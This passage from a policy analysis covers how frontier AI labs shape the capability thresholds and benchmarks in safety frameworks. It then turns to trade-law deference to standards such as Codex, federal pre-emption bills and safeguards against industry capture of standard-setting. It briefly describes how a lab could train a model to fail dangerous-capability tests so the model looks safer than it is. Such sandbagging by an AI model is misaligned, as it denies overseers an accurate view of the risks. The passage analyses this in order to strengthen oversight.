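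The choice of tasks has had an even larger effect. Two non-profits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, created a test of practical virology on which human experts score about 22%. GPT-4o scored about 30% in August 2024, and GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April 2026. If OpenAI had set its threshold at expert performance on this test, GPT-4o would have crossed it, but OpenAI placed that model below "High". This was defensible because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Anterola and colleagues found no widely accepted biological test that was still hard enough for the best models and covered the whole route from an idea to an attack.

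### Benchmarks that labs build or pay for

Several of the tests in that review come from the labs. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, developed TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI introduced it in its report on GPT-5, and no other lab had adopted it when Anterola and colleagues wrote. OpenAI therefore had a say in the questions, ran the test on its own model and decided what to publish. Anthropic's trials are the most relevant evidence in the review because they come closest to covering the full route to a weapon. However, Anthropic sets the task, the scoring and the pass mark, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials.

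Paying for a benchmark can also give a company some control over it, even if somebody else writes it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, except a set Epoch had held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, so some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it.

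No safety threshold depended on FrontierMath, and a lab normally wants a high score in mathematics. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the temptation is to score low. A lab that had seen the questions could train its model to refuse or fail those particular ones, making the model look safer than it was. Keeping a hidden set of questions helps prevent this, provided that the lab doesn't run the test itself.

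### Who declares a threshold crossed

In almost every framework, the company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, but does not specify in advance which results would cross the threshold. Anthropic gives its verdict in the report it publishes with the model.

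Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 shows how much freedom this allows. The company's higher biological threshold concerns models that "significantly help" capable teams to make weapons that could do more harm than any past catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that, at face value, Opus 4.7 and many earlier models already gave such teams significant help. But it said this very literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It added that it would probably revise the wording.

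Anthropic may well be right that the threshold is in the wrong place. A good search engine also helps a team of biologists, and a threshold that every recent model crosses can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. The company also deserves credit for explaining the problem publicly. Still, when a lab finds that its model crosses a threshold and then decides the threshold is wrong, someone outside the lab needs to confirm that judgment.

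Internal checks are weak at several companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, says that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and xAI has not said who makes the decision.

A single word can determine whether a threshold for automated AI research applies. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster. OpenAI's requires a model to cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's applies if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, and if automation could plausibly explain much of it.

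On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the statement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Under Google DeepMind's wording, an expectation would not have been enough. The word "expect" made Anthropic's rule stricter than its competitors' rules, and Anthropic applied it to itself. However, the declaration was also partly in the company's interest, because rapid progress is good news for the investors who read such filings.

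Anterola and colleagues had earlier tried to combine the three texts into a shared threshold. They first showed that Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers can amount to the same gain. A year at double speed produces 24 months of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produces 15, so each adds 12 months to the usual amount. But the fivefold speed requires a more capable model, so they chose it as the minimum that all three companies already accepted.

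They then applied it to Mythos Preview. Over the 134 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best score on an index of many benchmarks rose from 145 to 161, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress had become 2.66 times as fast. This is well below the threshold of 5 under a shared rule based on what every lab already accepts. But it is above Anthropic's own threshold of 2, which would at least have raised the question of how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The researchers present their figure as a minimum standard and leave companies free to be stricter, but the least demanding participant determines that minimum, as with consensus at Codex.

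### Who may revise it

A lab can change its own threshold at any time. Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pausing if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough. Under version 3.0, the company will only consider a pause, and its decision depends partly on what competitors are doing. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

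The same index gave Anthropic's framework a B−, the highest grade for any company's framework. It also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own commitments to pause, so the criticism applies to most of the leading labs. The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, but the change it describes appears in the published text.

Anthropic makes a serious argument that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on what several developers do. If a careful lab stops and a careless one carries on, the careless one may reach the dangerous capability first. But several labs now have clauses of this kind. If one loosens its safeguards, the others may do the same, and each can truthfully say that it is responding to a competitor.

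Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without explaining why. They suggest publishing a log of changes with reasons, which would let outsiders tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. SB 53 makes the problem worse because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. That gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them and word them vaguely.

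A threshold in an ISO standard would be harder to weaken, since national bodies would have to agree to the change, but it would also be harder to update. Fort notes that a committee may in theory start a revision before the usual five years are up, but the best models' scores on the virology test rose from about 30% to 52% in just 20 months. A standard could instead specify the procedure for setting the threshold and let a technical body update it, in which case the choice of technical body would matter more than the text of the standard.

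### What labs contribute

The best argument for involving labs is that they invented much of what the public rules now require. Ziosi and colleagues credit the labs' frameworks with introducing capability thresholds and fixed triggers for testing, which older risk standards lacked. Some frameworks also provide for outside experts to stress-test a model, which those standards rarely mention, and for reporting serious incidents, which the general ISO standards do not explicitly address. The Code of Practice and SB 53 adopted an idea that companies had already tried when they made frameworks compulsory or gave them official standing. To that extent, the labs' involvement probably made the rules stricter than a committee working from existing ISO texts would have.

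Labs also moved quickly. Twelve companies published frameworks within about two years of the first one, while SC 42 was still considering its standard for testing generative AI in April 2026. And a company has less reason to resist a rule it helped write, although this is only useful if the rule imposes a real requirement.

Clear examples of a lab tightening a shared rule during negotiations are much harder to find. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording is stricter than its competitors', but it applies only to Anthropic, and the shared threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose omits it. Neither Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 nor OpenAI's on GPT-5 obliges other labs to do the same.

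How drafters combine the labs' policies may matter more than whether they use them. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment of twelve frameworks, the median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. A framework that combined their strongest provisions on each point would score 54%. Each of those provisions already appears in at least one company's framework, which makes it difficult for the other companies to argue that it is impractical. The Forum's consensus on biological weapons instead kept what its members had in common. The INCITS committee could use either method for its frontier AI standard, but only the Forum's wording already exists as a finished text.

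## Deciding what legal force the standard will have

A shared threshold or test method changes little until people have a reason to follow it. Lawmakers can give them one by writing the standard into law, or by accepting that anyone who follows it has done enough and making everyone else justify their own approach. Lawyers call the second option deference. Codex food standards are still voluntary, but they have had deference since the WTO was established in 1995.

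### The two trade agreements

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Article 3.1 requires governments to base their measures on international standards where these exist. An annex defines the international standards for food safety as Codex's standards on additives, residues, contaminants, hygiene and methods of analysis.

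Under Article 3.2 of the WTO's SPS Agreement, a government measure that conforms to a Codex standard counts as necessary to protect health, and WTO judges presume that it is lawful. Article 3.3 allows a stricter measure if the government has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection in line with Article 5. That article requires a risk assessment and forbids measures that restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. Where the science is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure, but the government must look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

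The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, covers other technical rules for products, including labelling rules that do not directly concern food safety. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards, including unfinished ones whose completion is "imminent", as a basis for their regulations, unless a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Article 2.5 rewards governments for following international standards, much as the SPS Agreement does. If a regulation follows an international standard and serves one of the aims the agreement lists, such as health, safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can try to prove otherwise.

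### The hormones and sardines rulings

The SPS Agreement's first major test was a complaint by the United States and Canada against the European ban on hormone-treated beef. Codex had adopted standards for five of the hormones by a narrow vote in 1995. A WTO panel ruled that a measure was "based on" a Codex standard only if it gave the same level of protection. Under that reading, any stricter rule would have needed special justification.

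In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which reviewed panel rulings, rejected this interpretation. It reasoned that a rule can build on a standard without conforming to it, and that the panel's approach would have turned Codex's recommendations into binding norms. It also held that governments have an "autonomous right" to choose their own level of protection. A government that complains about a stricter rule must therefore make its case first.

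Suppose Codex has set a limit of 6 milligrams per kilogram for a drug residue. A country's position would then depend on its own limit:

| National rule | Position under the SPS Agreement |
|---|---|
| The Codex standard in full | WTO judges presume that the rule is lawful, and the complainant must rebut this |
| Some elements of the Codex standard | No presumption, but the complainant must still make its case first |
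| A limit of 4 mg | Lawful if a risk assessment supports it; the complainant must make its case first |
| A limit of 8 mg, or none | Exporters have little reason to complain |

The Europeans still lost, because the Appellate Body found that they had not based their ban on a risk assessment. They kept the ban anyway, and the resulting trade sanctions were still in litigation ten years later (WTO, *United States*, 2008).

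The 1998 ruling made the risk assessment somewhat easier to produce. A government does not have to show that the risk exceeds a minimum size, and it can consider dangers that cannot be quantified in a laboratory, including the "risk in human societies as they actually exist". However, it can't rely only on the theoretical doubt that remains because science never proves anything completely safe.

The sardines case concerned the TBT Agreement. A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru wanted to sell a different species under names such as "Peruvian sardines", which a 1978 Codex standard allowed. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts, and that a government may not ignore relevant parts of a standard because they are inconvenient. It also held that a standard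 can count under the agreement even if the body that wrote it did not reach consensus.

The Appellate Body sided with Europe on the burden of proof, though, so Peru had to show that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve Europe's aims of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition. Peru succeeded partly because the evidence did not establish that consumers in most European countries understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*.

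The sardines standard was 17 years old when the TBT Agreement took effect. Its drafters wrote it as a voluntary text and could hardly have expected it to decide a lawsuit. A company that helps write a voluntary AI standard today may also be helping to write a future legal test, whether or not it intends to.

### Whether a floor became a ceiling

A government with a sound risk assessment can set a stricter limit than Codex does, and under the TBT Agreement the complainant has to prove that the international standard would achieve the government's objective. Russ and colleagues therefore overstate the legal force of Codex standards when they warn of them becoming "a ceiling rather than a floor" for health policy.

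Codex standards have never worked well as a minimum either. Trade law gives countries with lax rules little reason to tighten them, because exporters seldom object to rules that make a market easy to enter. The pressure therefore falls almost entirely on countries that want to be stricter.

The claim is more convincing as a description of what governments do when they are afraid of a dispute. Suppose a health ministry values a strict advertising rule at $10 million. It sees a 50% chance of a formal complaint, which would cost $5 million to defend. It puts its chance of losing at 40%, and losing would bring sanctions worth $40 million. The expected cost is:

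0.5 × (5 + 0.4 × 40) = $10.5 million

The ministry would drop the rule, even though it would probably have won the case. If the Codex text acknowledged that countries may have such rules, and this cut the chance of losing to 10%, the expected cost would fall to $4.5 million and the ministry would go ahead.

This gives countries and interest groups reason to contest even minor wording, such as the footnote recording that some countries regulate toddler drinks as breast-milk substitutes. Russ and colleagues think health advocates probably sought the footnote to protect those countries in trade disputes. The United States opposed it and argued that Codex standards should be global.

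### Complaints outside the courtroom

Russ and colleagues collected 245 WTO interventions from 1995 to 2019 that questioned, complained about or made requests about restrictions on selling milk formula. None was part of a formal dispute. Of these, 135 came up while countries were applying to join the WTO. The other 110 were addressed to existing members, 58 of them in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. Most came from large exporters such as the United States, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand, and concerned the policies of poorer countries.

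The total mixes polite questions with serious objections, so it is a poor measure of how much pressure a typical country felt. The change in what exporters asked is more informative. Before 2014, they mainly asked whether rules were transparent and treated imports fairly. Since then, they have mostly asked whether rules comply with Codex or other international standards, have a scientific basis or restrict trade too much.

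The most detailed case is from Thailand, which proposed a law to restrict formula marketing and faced 21 interventions at the WTO over 20 months. Nearly all of them were questions about the law's scientific rationale or claims that it did not conform to Codex standards. Thailand then passed a weaker version, which allowed advertising of products for young children as long as the advertisements did not suggest the products were for infants. It also cut the maximum prison term from three years to one, and the maximum fine from 300,000 baht to 100,000.

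The order of events fits the claim that trade complaints weakened the law, and the exporters had objected to some of the provisions that Thailand changed. But formula companies could also have lobbied the Thai government directly, and legislators often soften bills for domestic reasons. Russ and colleagues chose Thailand because it was a rare case in which they could see both versions of the law. Estimating how often such pressure works would require a matching list of countries that received complaints and kept their rules.

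### Did the WTO draw industry into Codex?

Klotz (2018) counted delegates at more than 850 meetings of 43 Codex committees between 1963 and 2015 in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*. Non-governmental organisations, which Klotz describes as mostly industry associations, sent an average of 103 people a year before 1995 and 366 after. National delegations also grew, from 974 people a year to 2,449, so the non-governmental share of all delegates rose only from 9% to 13%. Klotz counts company employees in national delegations as state delegates, so these figures do not give industry's full share.

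A before-and-after comparison like this is weak evidence that the WTO caused the increase. If 43 non-governmental delegates had attended in 1963 and the number had grown by a little over 5% every year, with no change of pace in 1995, the averages before and after would have been almost exactly the ones observed. Other things changed too. The average number of countries taking part rose from 74 to 144, and only five of the 15 committees on particular commodities existed both before and throughout the talks that created the WTO.

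Attendance at some committees, including those on hygiene and labelling, began to rise during those talks, which started in 1986. Klotz suggests that participants may have adjusted before the new rules took effect. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since a rise at almost any time after 1986 would fit it.

Some industries had strong reasons to attend well before the WTO existed. GIFAP, as the pesticide manufacturers' association was called until the mid-1990s, sent an average of ten people to the committee on pesticide residues, more than any country did. The rate at which Codex adopted new standards jumped in 1981 and then stayed roughly constant, rather than rising after 1995 as Klotz had expected. Codex did later revise and amend existing standards more often.

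Klotz presents the work as a preliminary description and hopes to measure the causal effect later. One way would be to compare Codex with the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which also writes food standards but is not named in the SPS Agreement. If non-governmental attendance had tripled at Codex and doubled at the other body, the WTO could explain only the difference. The test would be imperfect, because a company with a limited travel budget might move its staff from one body to the other.

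### The argument in three premises

The case against deference is a chain of three claims:

| Premise | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Deference raises the stakes of a standard | The treaty texts, the two rulings and the complaints that cite Codex | Good |
| Higher stakes draw in more industry | Klotz's counts | Suggestive, with no comparison group |
| More industry makes the standard laxer | Positions on cross-promotion, and the mixed result on follow-up formula | Weak |

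If all three are true, giving legal force to a standard will tend to weaken it. But higher stakes also give other participants a reason to resist. Studies that Klotz reviews suggest that after 1995 governments tried harder to make Codex standards fit their existing rules, and that consensus became harder to reach. A government with strict rules has as much reason to do this as one with lax rules. Deference might therefore produce longer negotiations without changing the average result.

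Trade stakes can also affect a standard even when industry sends no more delegates. A few weeks before the nutrition committee's 2019 meeting, Mexico told the WTO council on intellectual property that proposals to ban cross-promotion should be checked against trademark rules. The committee then removed the term "cross-promotion" from its draft. Russ and colleagues regard this as unusually clear evidence that trade politics influences Codex, though other governments opposed the ban for their own reasons and the committee might have dropped it anyway.

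### How trade law would treat an AI standard

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, so no AI standards body can have the status that Codex has under it. The TBT Agreement might apply. Its rules on technical regulations name no standards body, and it defines a standard as a document that a "recognized body" has approved. ISO and the IEC would almost certainly qualify as recognized bodies, since the agreement takes many of its definitions from one of their guides.

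In a 2012 dispute about labels for dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. NAAIMES and the Frontier Model Forum both restrict their membership, so neither could claim deference under WTO rules for its own texts. National standards bodies could still bring the same wording to ISO, where it would gain legal standing.

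The TBT Agreement covers goods and the ways of producing them, but expressly excludes services, which the ISO and IEC guide also covers. A robot or a medical scanner that contains AI is a good. A lab that sells access to a model over the internet looks more like a provider of services, and WTO members have never settled how to classify a model that customers download. The separate agreement on services requires much less deference to international standards than Codex receives. Judges need only take account of standards that the regulating country itself applies, and only in sectors where that country has made commitments to foreign suppliers.

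Even where the TBT Agreement applies, omitting a pass mark makes a standard lax but leaves governments a lot of room to be stricter. Suppose ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned standard for testing generative AI, explains how to run a test but sets no pass mark. A country could require companies to use the ISO method and choose its own mark without contradicting the standard. If ISO later added a pass mark of 50%, a country that wanted a stricter mark of 20% could expect a complaint.

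The threat of a formal ruling has also weakened. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, so governments that lost before a panel could stall by appealing. But neither the formula complaints nor the US Mission's letter against the EU's Code of Practice depended on a ruling. A country that regulates AI more strictly than an ISO standard may face similar pressure whether or not trade law covers the product.

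### Presumptions and safe harbours

In Europe, an AI standard can gain legal force more directly. Unlike WTO deference, which protects a government from other governments, the EU's presumption of conformity protects a company from regulators if it follows the harmonised standard. A company that does not follow the standard has to show that its own approach meets the legal requirements.

The presumption matters most where the standard requires less than the Act. A regulator then has to notice the gap and prove that a company that met the standard still broke the law. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite a weak standard, but a refusal is disruptive when companies are already waiting for a standard and the Act's deadlines are slipping.

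The Code of Practice gives frontier labs a recognised way to show that they comply. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would also give them a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide. The labs would therefore have more to gain from shaping that standard than they had from shaping the Code. To do so, they would have to work through national standards bodies, where few of them seem to be active so far.

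A safe harbour can go further by protecting a company from liability if it follows a standard. Suppose a standard requires a lab to run one test for biological risk. The lab's model passes, but a second test that the lab ran privately suggests the model is dangerous. The lab releases the model, someone uses it to cause harm, and the victims sue. If the standard has no legal force, the court can weigh both results. If it creates a presumption, the victims can use the second result to rebut it, if they can obtain that result. A complete safe harbour protects the lab from liability regardless of the second result.

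Safe harbours give companies a reason to adopt a voluntary standard, and they let a small developer find out in advance what it has to do. This is why Ball's plan for private certification offers protection from lawsuits. But a complete safe harbour removes the incentive to look for dangers that the standard's drafters missed. This is a greater problem for AI than for food, because the dangers of new models are less familiar.

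### Federal bills that override state law

Pre-emption, in which a national law overrides local ones, is the clearest case of a ceiling. Under the SPS Agreement, a country can use evidence to justify more protection than Codex offers, but a state whose law Congress has pre-empted cannot, however good its evidence.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. A time limit makes pre-emption less risky, but AI can change a lot in three years.

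That June, Anthropic said publicly that Congress should not block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

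The figures resemble those in California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for, while the draft would use them to limit when the government can act. The word "imminent" would restrict the government further. A model might teach someone to make a weapon that takes a year to build, and a court could reasonably doubt that the danger was imminent on the day of release.

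Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators and would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, while leaving child safety laws in place. They differ on several points:

- **Evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act sets licensing requirements for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, they could certify themselves, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
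- **Blocking a model.** Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.
- **State action.** Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- **Later standards.** Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

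Hashim's article is an opinion piece, but it also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions than its rival on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Those provisions achieve little, however, if the government can't act on what the evaluators find.

The ban on later standards may be the most important difference. Codex can revise a residue limit when the science changes, and a country can set a stricter one in the meantime. Under the draft, neither the states nor the Commerce Department could tighten the rules, so any improvement would require a new act of Congress.

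There is a reasonable case for the court test, because an administration could use the power to block models to punish a company it dislikes, and an independent judge would protect against that. Hashim says the government has already targeted Anthropic, which would explain the company's caution. But a judge could provide this protection and still give weight to an independent evaluator's findings. The draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

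Anthropic first defended the draft as sensible policies that it had advocated since June. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs called the wording on pre-emption "not precise enough". On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it and that the team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

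Congress has not adopted the draft, so it is evidence of what a lab asked for but not of capture. It could become more useful later, because researchers rarely have a lab's full request, with a date and a rival bill for comparison. If a future law copied the draft's court test, Anthropic's influence would be hard to deny. It would be harder to determine whether the test had done more to protect the public from political interference or to protect labs from regulation.

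## Choosing safeguards against capture

The more legal force a standard has, the more it matters who shaped it. Rule-makers can limit an industry's influence in several ways, but each blocks only some forms of it. Keeping company staff out of a delegation, for example, doesn't stop the delegation from relying on a misleading company study. Most safeguards also reduce the expertise available, slow the work or make the industry less willing to comply.

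### Limits on company staff in delegations

National policy determines who may sit in a Codex delegation, as Boatwright and colleagues point out, so a government can restrict company staff without waiting for other countries to agree. New Zealand does this through its Ministry for Primary Industries' *Attendance at Codex sessions* (2024), which allows only officials to be delegates. People from companies or consumer groups may join as advisers, but they cannot vote and may address the meeting only if the head of delegation asks them to. Before inviting an adviser, the head of delegation considers whether the session needs that person's knowledge, whether written comments would do instead, and how many advisers a balanced delegation would require.

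These rules prevent a company employee from speaking for the country on the company's own initiative, and the delegation loses little expertise because the adviser still sits with the officials. Their weakness is that advisers pay their own costs, which a dairy company can afford more easily than a consumer group, so a delegation may be unbalanced even if its head wants balance.

Officials can sincerely argue an industry's case even when no industry adviser is present. Every member of New Zealand's delegation also has a duty to promote the country's interests, and New Zealand is one of the world's largest dairy exporters. During the talks on follow-up formula, it wanted to delete the sentence against adding sucrose and fructose to toddler drinks. The current version of the rules came later, but nothing in it would have prevented this.

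An officials-only rule would be harder to apply in AI because the national bodies on SC 42, the international AI committee, depend heavily on company experts, and few have officials who could replace them. These bodies could still limit lab employees to an advisory role. The employees would attend and answer questions, while people with no stake in the products would present the national position and vote.

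### Screening outside organisations

WHO, one of Codex's two parent bodies, is stricter about industry than Codex is. Its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2016, requires WHO to examine an organisation's interests before working with it and rules out any engagement with the tobacco and arms industries. Codex, by contrast, is open to both trade associations and company staff.

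Some governments have tried to make Codex more independent of its parent organizations, WHO and FAO. Russ and colleagues found that in November 2017 the United States told the WTO committee on food safety measures that Codex should be independent of both. Four months later, the United States and Argentina argued in the same committee that Codex standards took precedence over those of WHO and FAO because the SPS Agreement names Codex.

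WHO has some financial leverage over Codex, but withholding money to protect health policy may leave Codex more dependent on companies. WHO officials described a reluctance to give Codex more money because Codex guidelines did not always follow WHO policy. Some Codex members complained that the existing funding was too small and uncertain, and that Codex often had to ask governments and even industry for donations.

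WHO can refuse to deal with tobacco companies because it does not need their help to advise people against smoking. An AI standards body needs the labs' models and test results, so a complete ban would hamper its work far more. It could still copy WHO's screening by requiring every organisation that applies to take part to name its main funders. This would make it easier to spot a corporate-funded body with an academic-sounding name.

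### Disclosure and cooling-off periods for experts

Disclosure takes little effort and helps readers see where to examine a panel's reasoning more closely. How much they learn depends on what the disclosure form covers. A form that covered every industry role in the past ten years, with dates and payments, would have given both sides in the aspartame dispute the same facts to argue about.

A cooling-off period goes further by excluding an expert until some years after a tie has ended. This weakens the industry's hold on the people who assess the risk, but it also shrinks the pool. Suppose 40 people are qualified to assess whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon:

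| Rule | Experts it excludes | Experts left |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 40 |
| No current ties to a lab | 10 | 30 |
| No ties in the past two years | 16 | 24 |
| No ties in the past five years | 21 | 19 |

It would be difficult to fill a panel of 12 from 19 experts if the panel also needs virologists, statisticians and people from several continents. The remaining experts' knowledge may also be out of date, since anyone who left a lab five years ago left about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

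A panel can hear recent lab employees as witnesses but keep them out of the room when it decides. It also needs a rule on shares, because a researcher may leave a lab and keep a stake in it for years. A rule based only on employment dates would treat that person as independent.

### Money for poorer countries and civil society

FAO and WHO set up the Codex Trust Fund for developing countries in 2004. In its first 12 years, the fund raised $18 million of the $40 million it sought, from 15 member states. According to a WHO news item, *Public health round-up*, the final evaluation found that the fund had substantially increased participation. But Silva and colleagues found that middle- and high-income countries took part more than low-income countries in the nutrition committee's sessions from 2009 to 2019.

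Travel money has limited effect if nobody at home has time to prepare a position. The second fund, which runs from 2016 to 2027, therefore focuses on barriers within countries, such as weak national Codex offices and a lack of political support. It aimed to raise $3.3 million a year, almost exactly the first fund's annual target, which that fund missed. WHO's *How much funding can be applied for?* gives a maximum of $150,000 per country over three years, or $50,000 a year. If the fund met its target and had no other expenses, it could support 66 countries at a time at the maximum rate. With the first fund's actual income of $1.5 million a year, it could support 30. Boatwright and colleagues count 104 eligible countries and 27 taking part.

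The European Commission also funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standard-setting. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission put its average annual grants at €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These grants cover work on all kinds of standards, including those for toys, machinery and AI.

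The grants have let most of the four organisations do more than attend meetings of JTC 21, the European AI committee. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly observes. Small Business Standards represents firms, though, so an auditor should not count it as civil society. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations struggle to contribute to international standards and that patchy participation at national level weakens them. That is a serious limit because the national bodies have the votes.

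Reserving posts costs less than paying for people to take part. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The Forum only gives advice, but a standards committee could pair its editors in the same way. This would affect a standard's wording more than adding ten participants who hold no post. However, neither funding nor reserved posts would correct one-sided data.

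### The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to her that the Commission had not made the development of AI standards open, balanced and accountable. The group wanted the Commission to disclose who employs JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

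Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she posed 13 questions and asked to see a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She also challenged a statement officials had made that January in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that they were not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. She found this difficult to reconcile with court rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

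In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the standards were drafted. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The Commission also confirmed that it had judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management. Public oversight therefore blocked at least one outcome that large American technology firms had reportedly wanted.

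The Commission conceded almost nothing on openness. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the public interest that justifies releasing finished standards does not extend to drafts, agendas and minutes. It also argued that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But once a standard has legal effect, it is too late to influence the drafters' choice of wording.

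In a separate reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft through the national bodies before the final vote. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about AI standards, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), states that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Outsiders can read the draft during the consultation, but they still cannot find out who asked for each clause.

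The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude every company that provides AI systems from JTC 21. This is a good reason not to exclude people with conflicts, but a weak argument against requiring disclosure. The Commission had earlier cited data protection as a reason not to publish the member list. Publishing a table of employers without personal names would avoid most of that problem.

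A figure in the reply shows why such a table is needed. According to the Commission, a questionnaire in JTC 21 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire went out, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The membership may have changed, people outside industry may have been more likely to answer, or some of the "independents" may be consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check these explanations because the results are on an internal platform.

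In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again to ask what legal means the European Commission could use to demand more openness (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on whether the public interest could also require the release of minutes and participant lists.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of their work. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions, which she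 cannot force it to follow. The 14-month inquiry produced a much fuller public account of how the Commission supervises JTC 21, but the names of the members' employers remained secret.

### Giving the drafting to a public body

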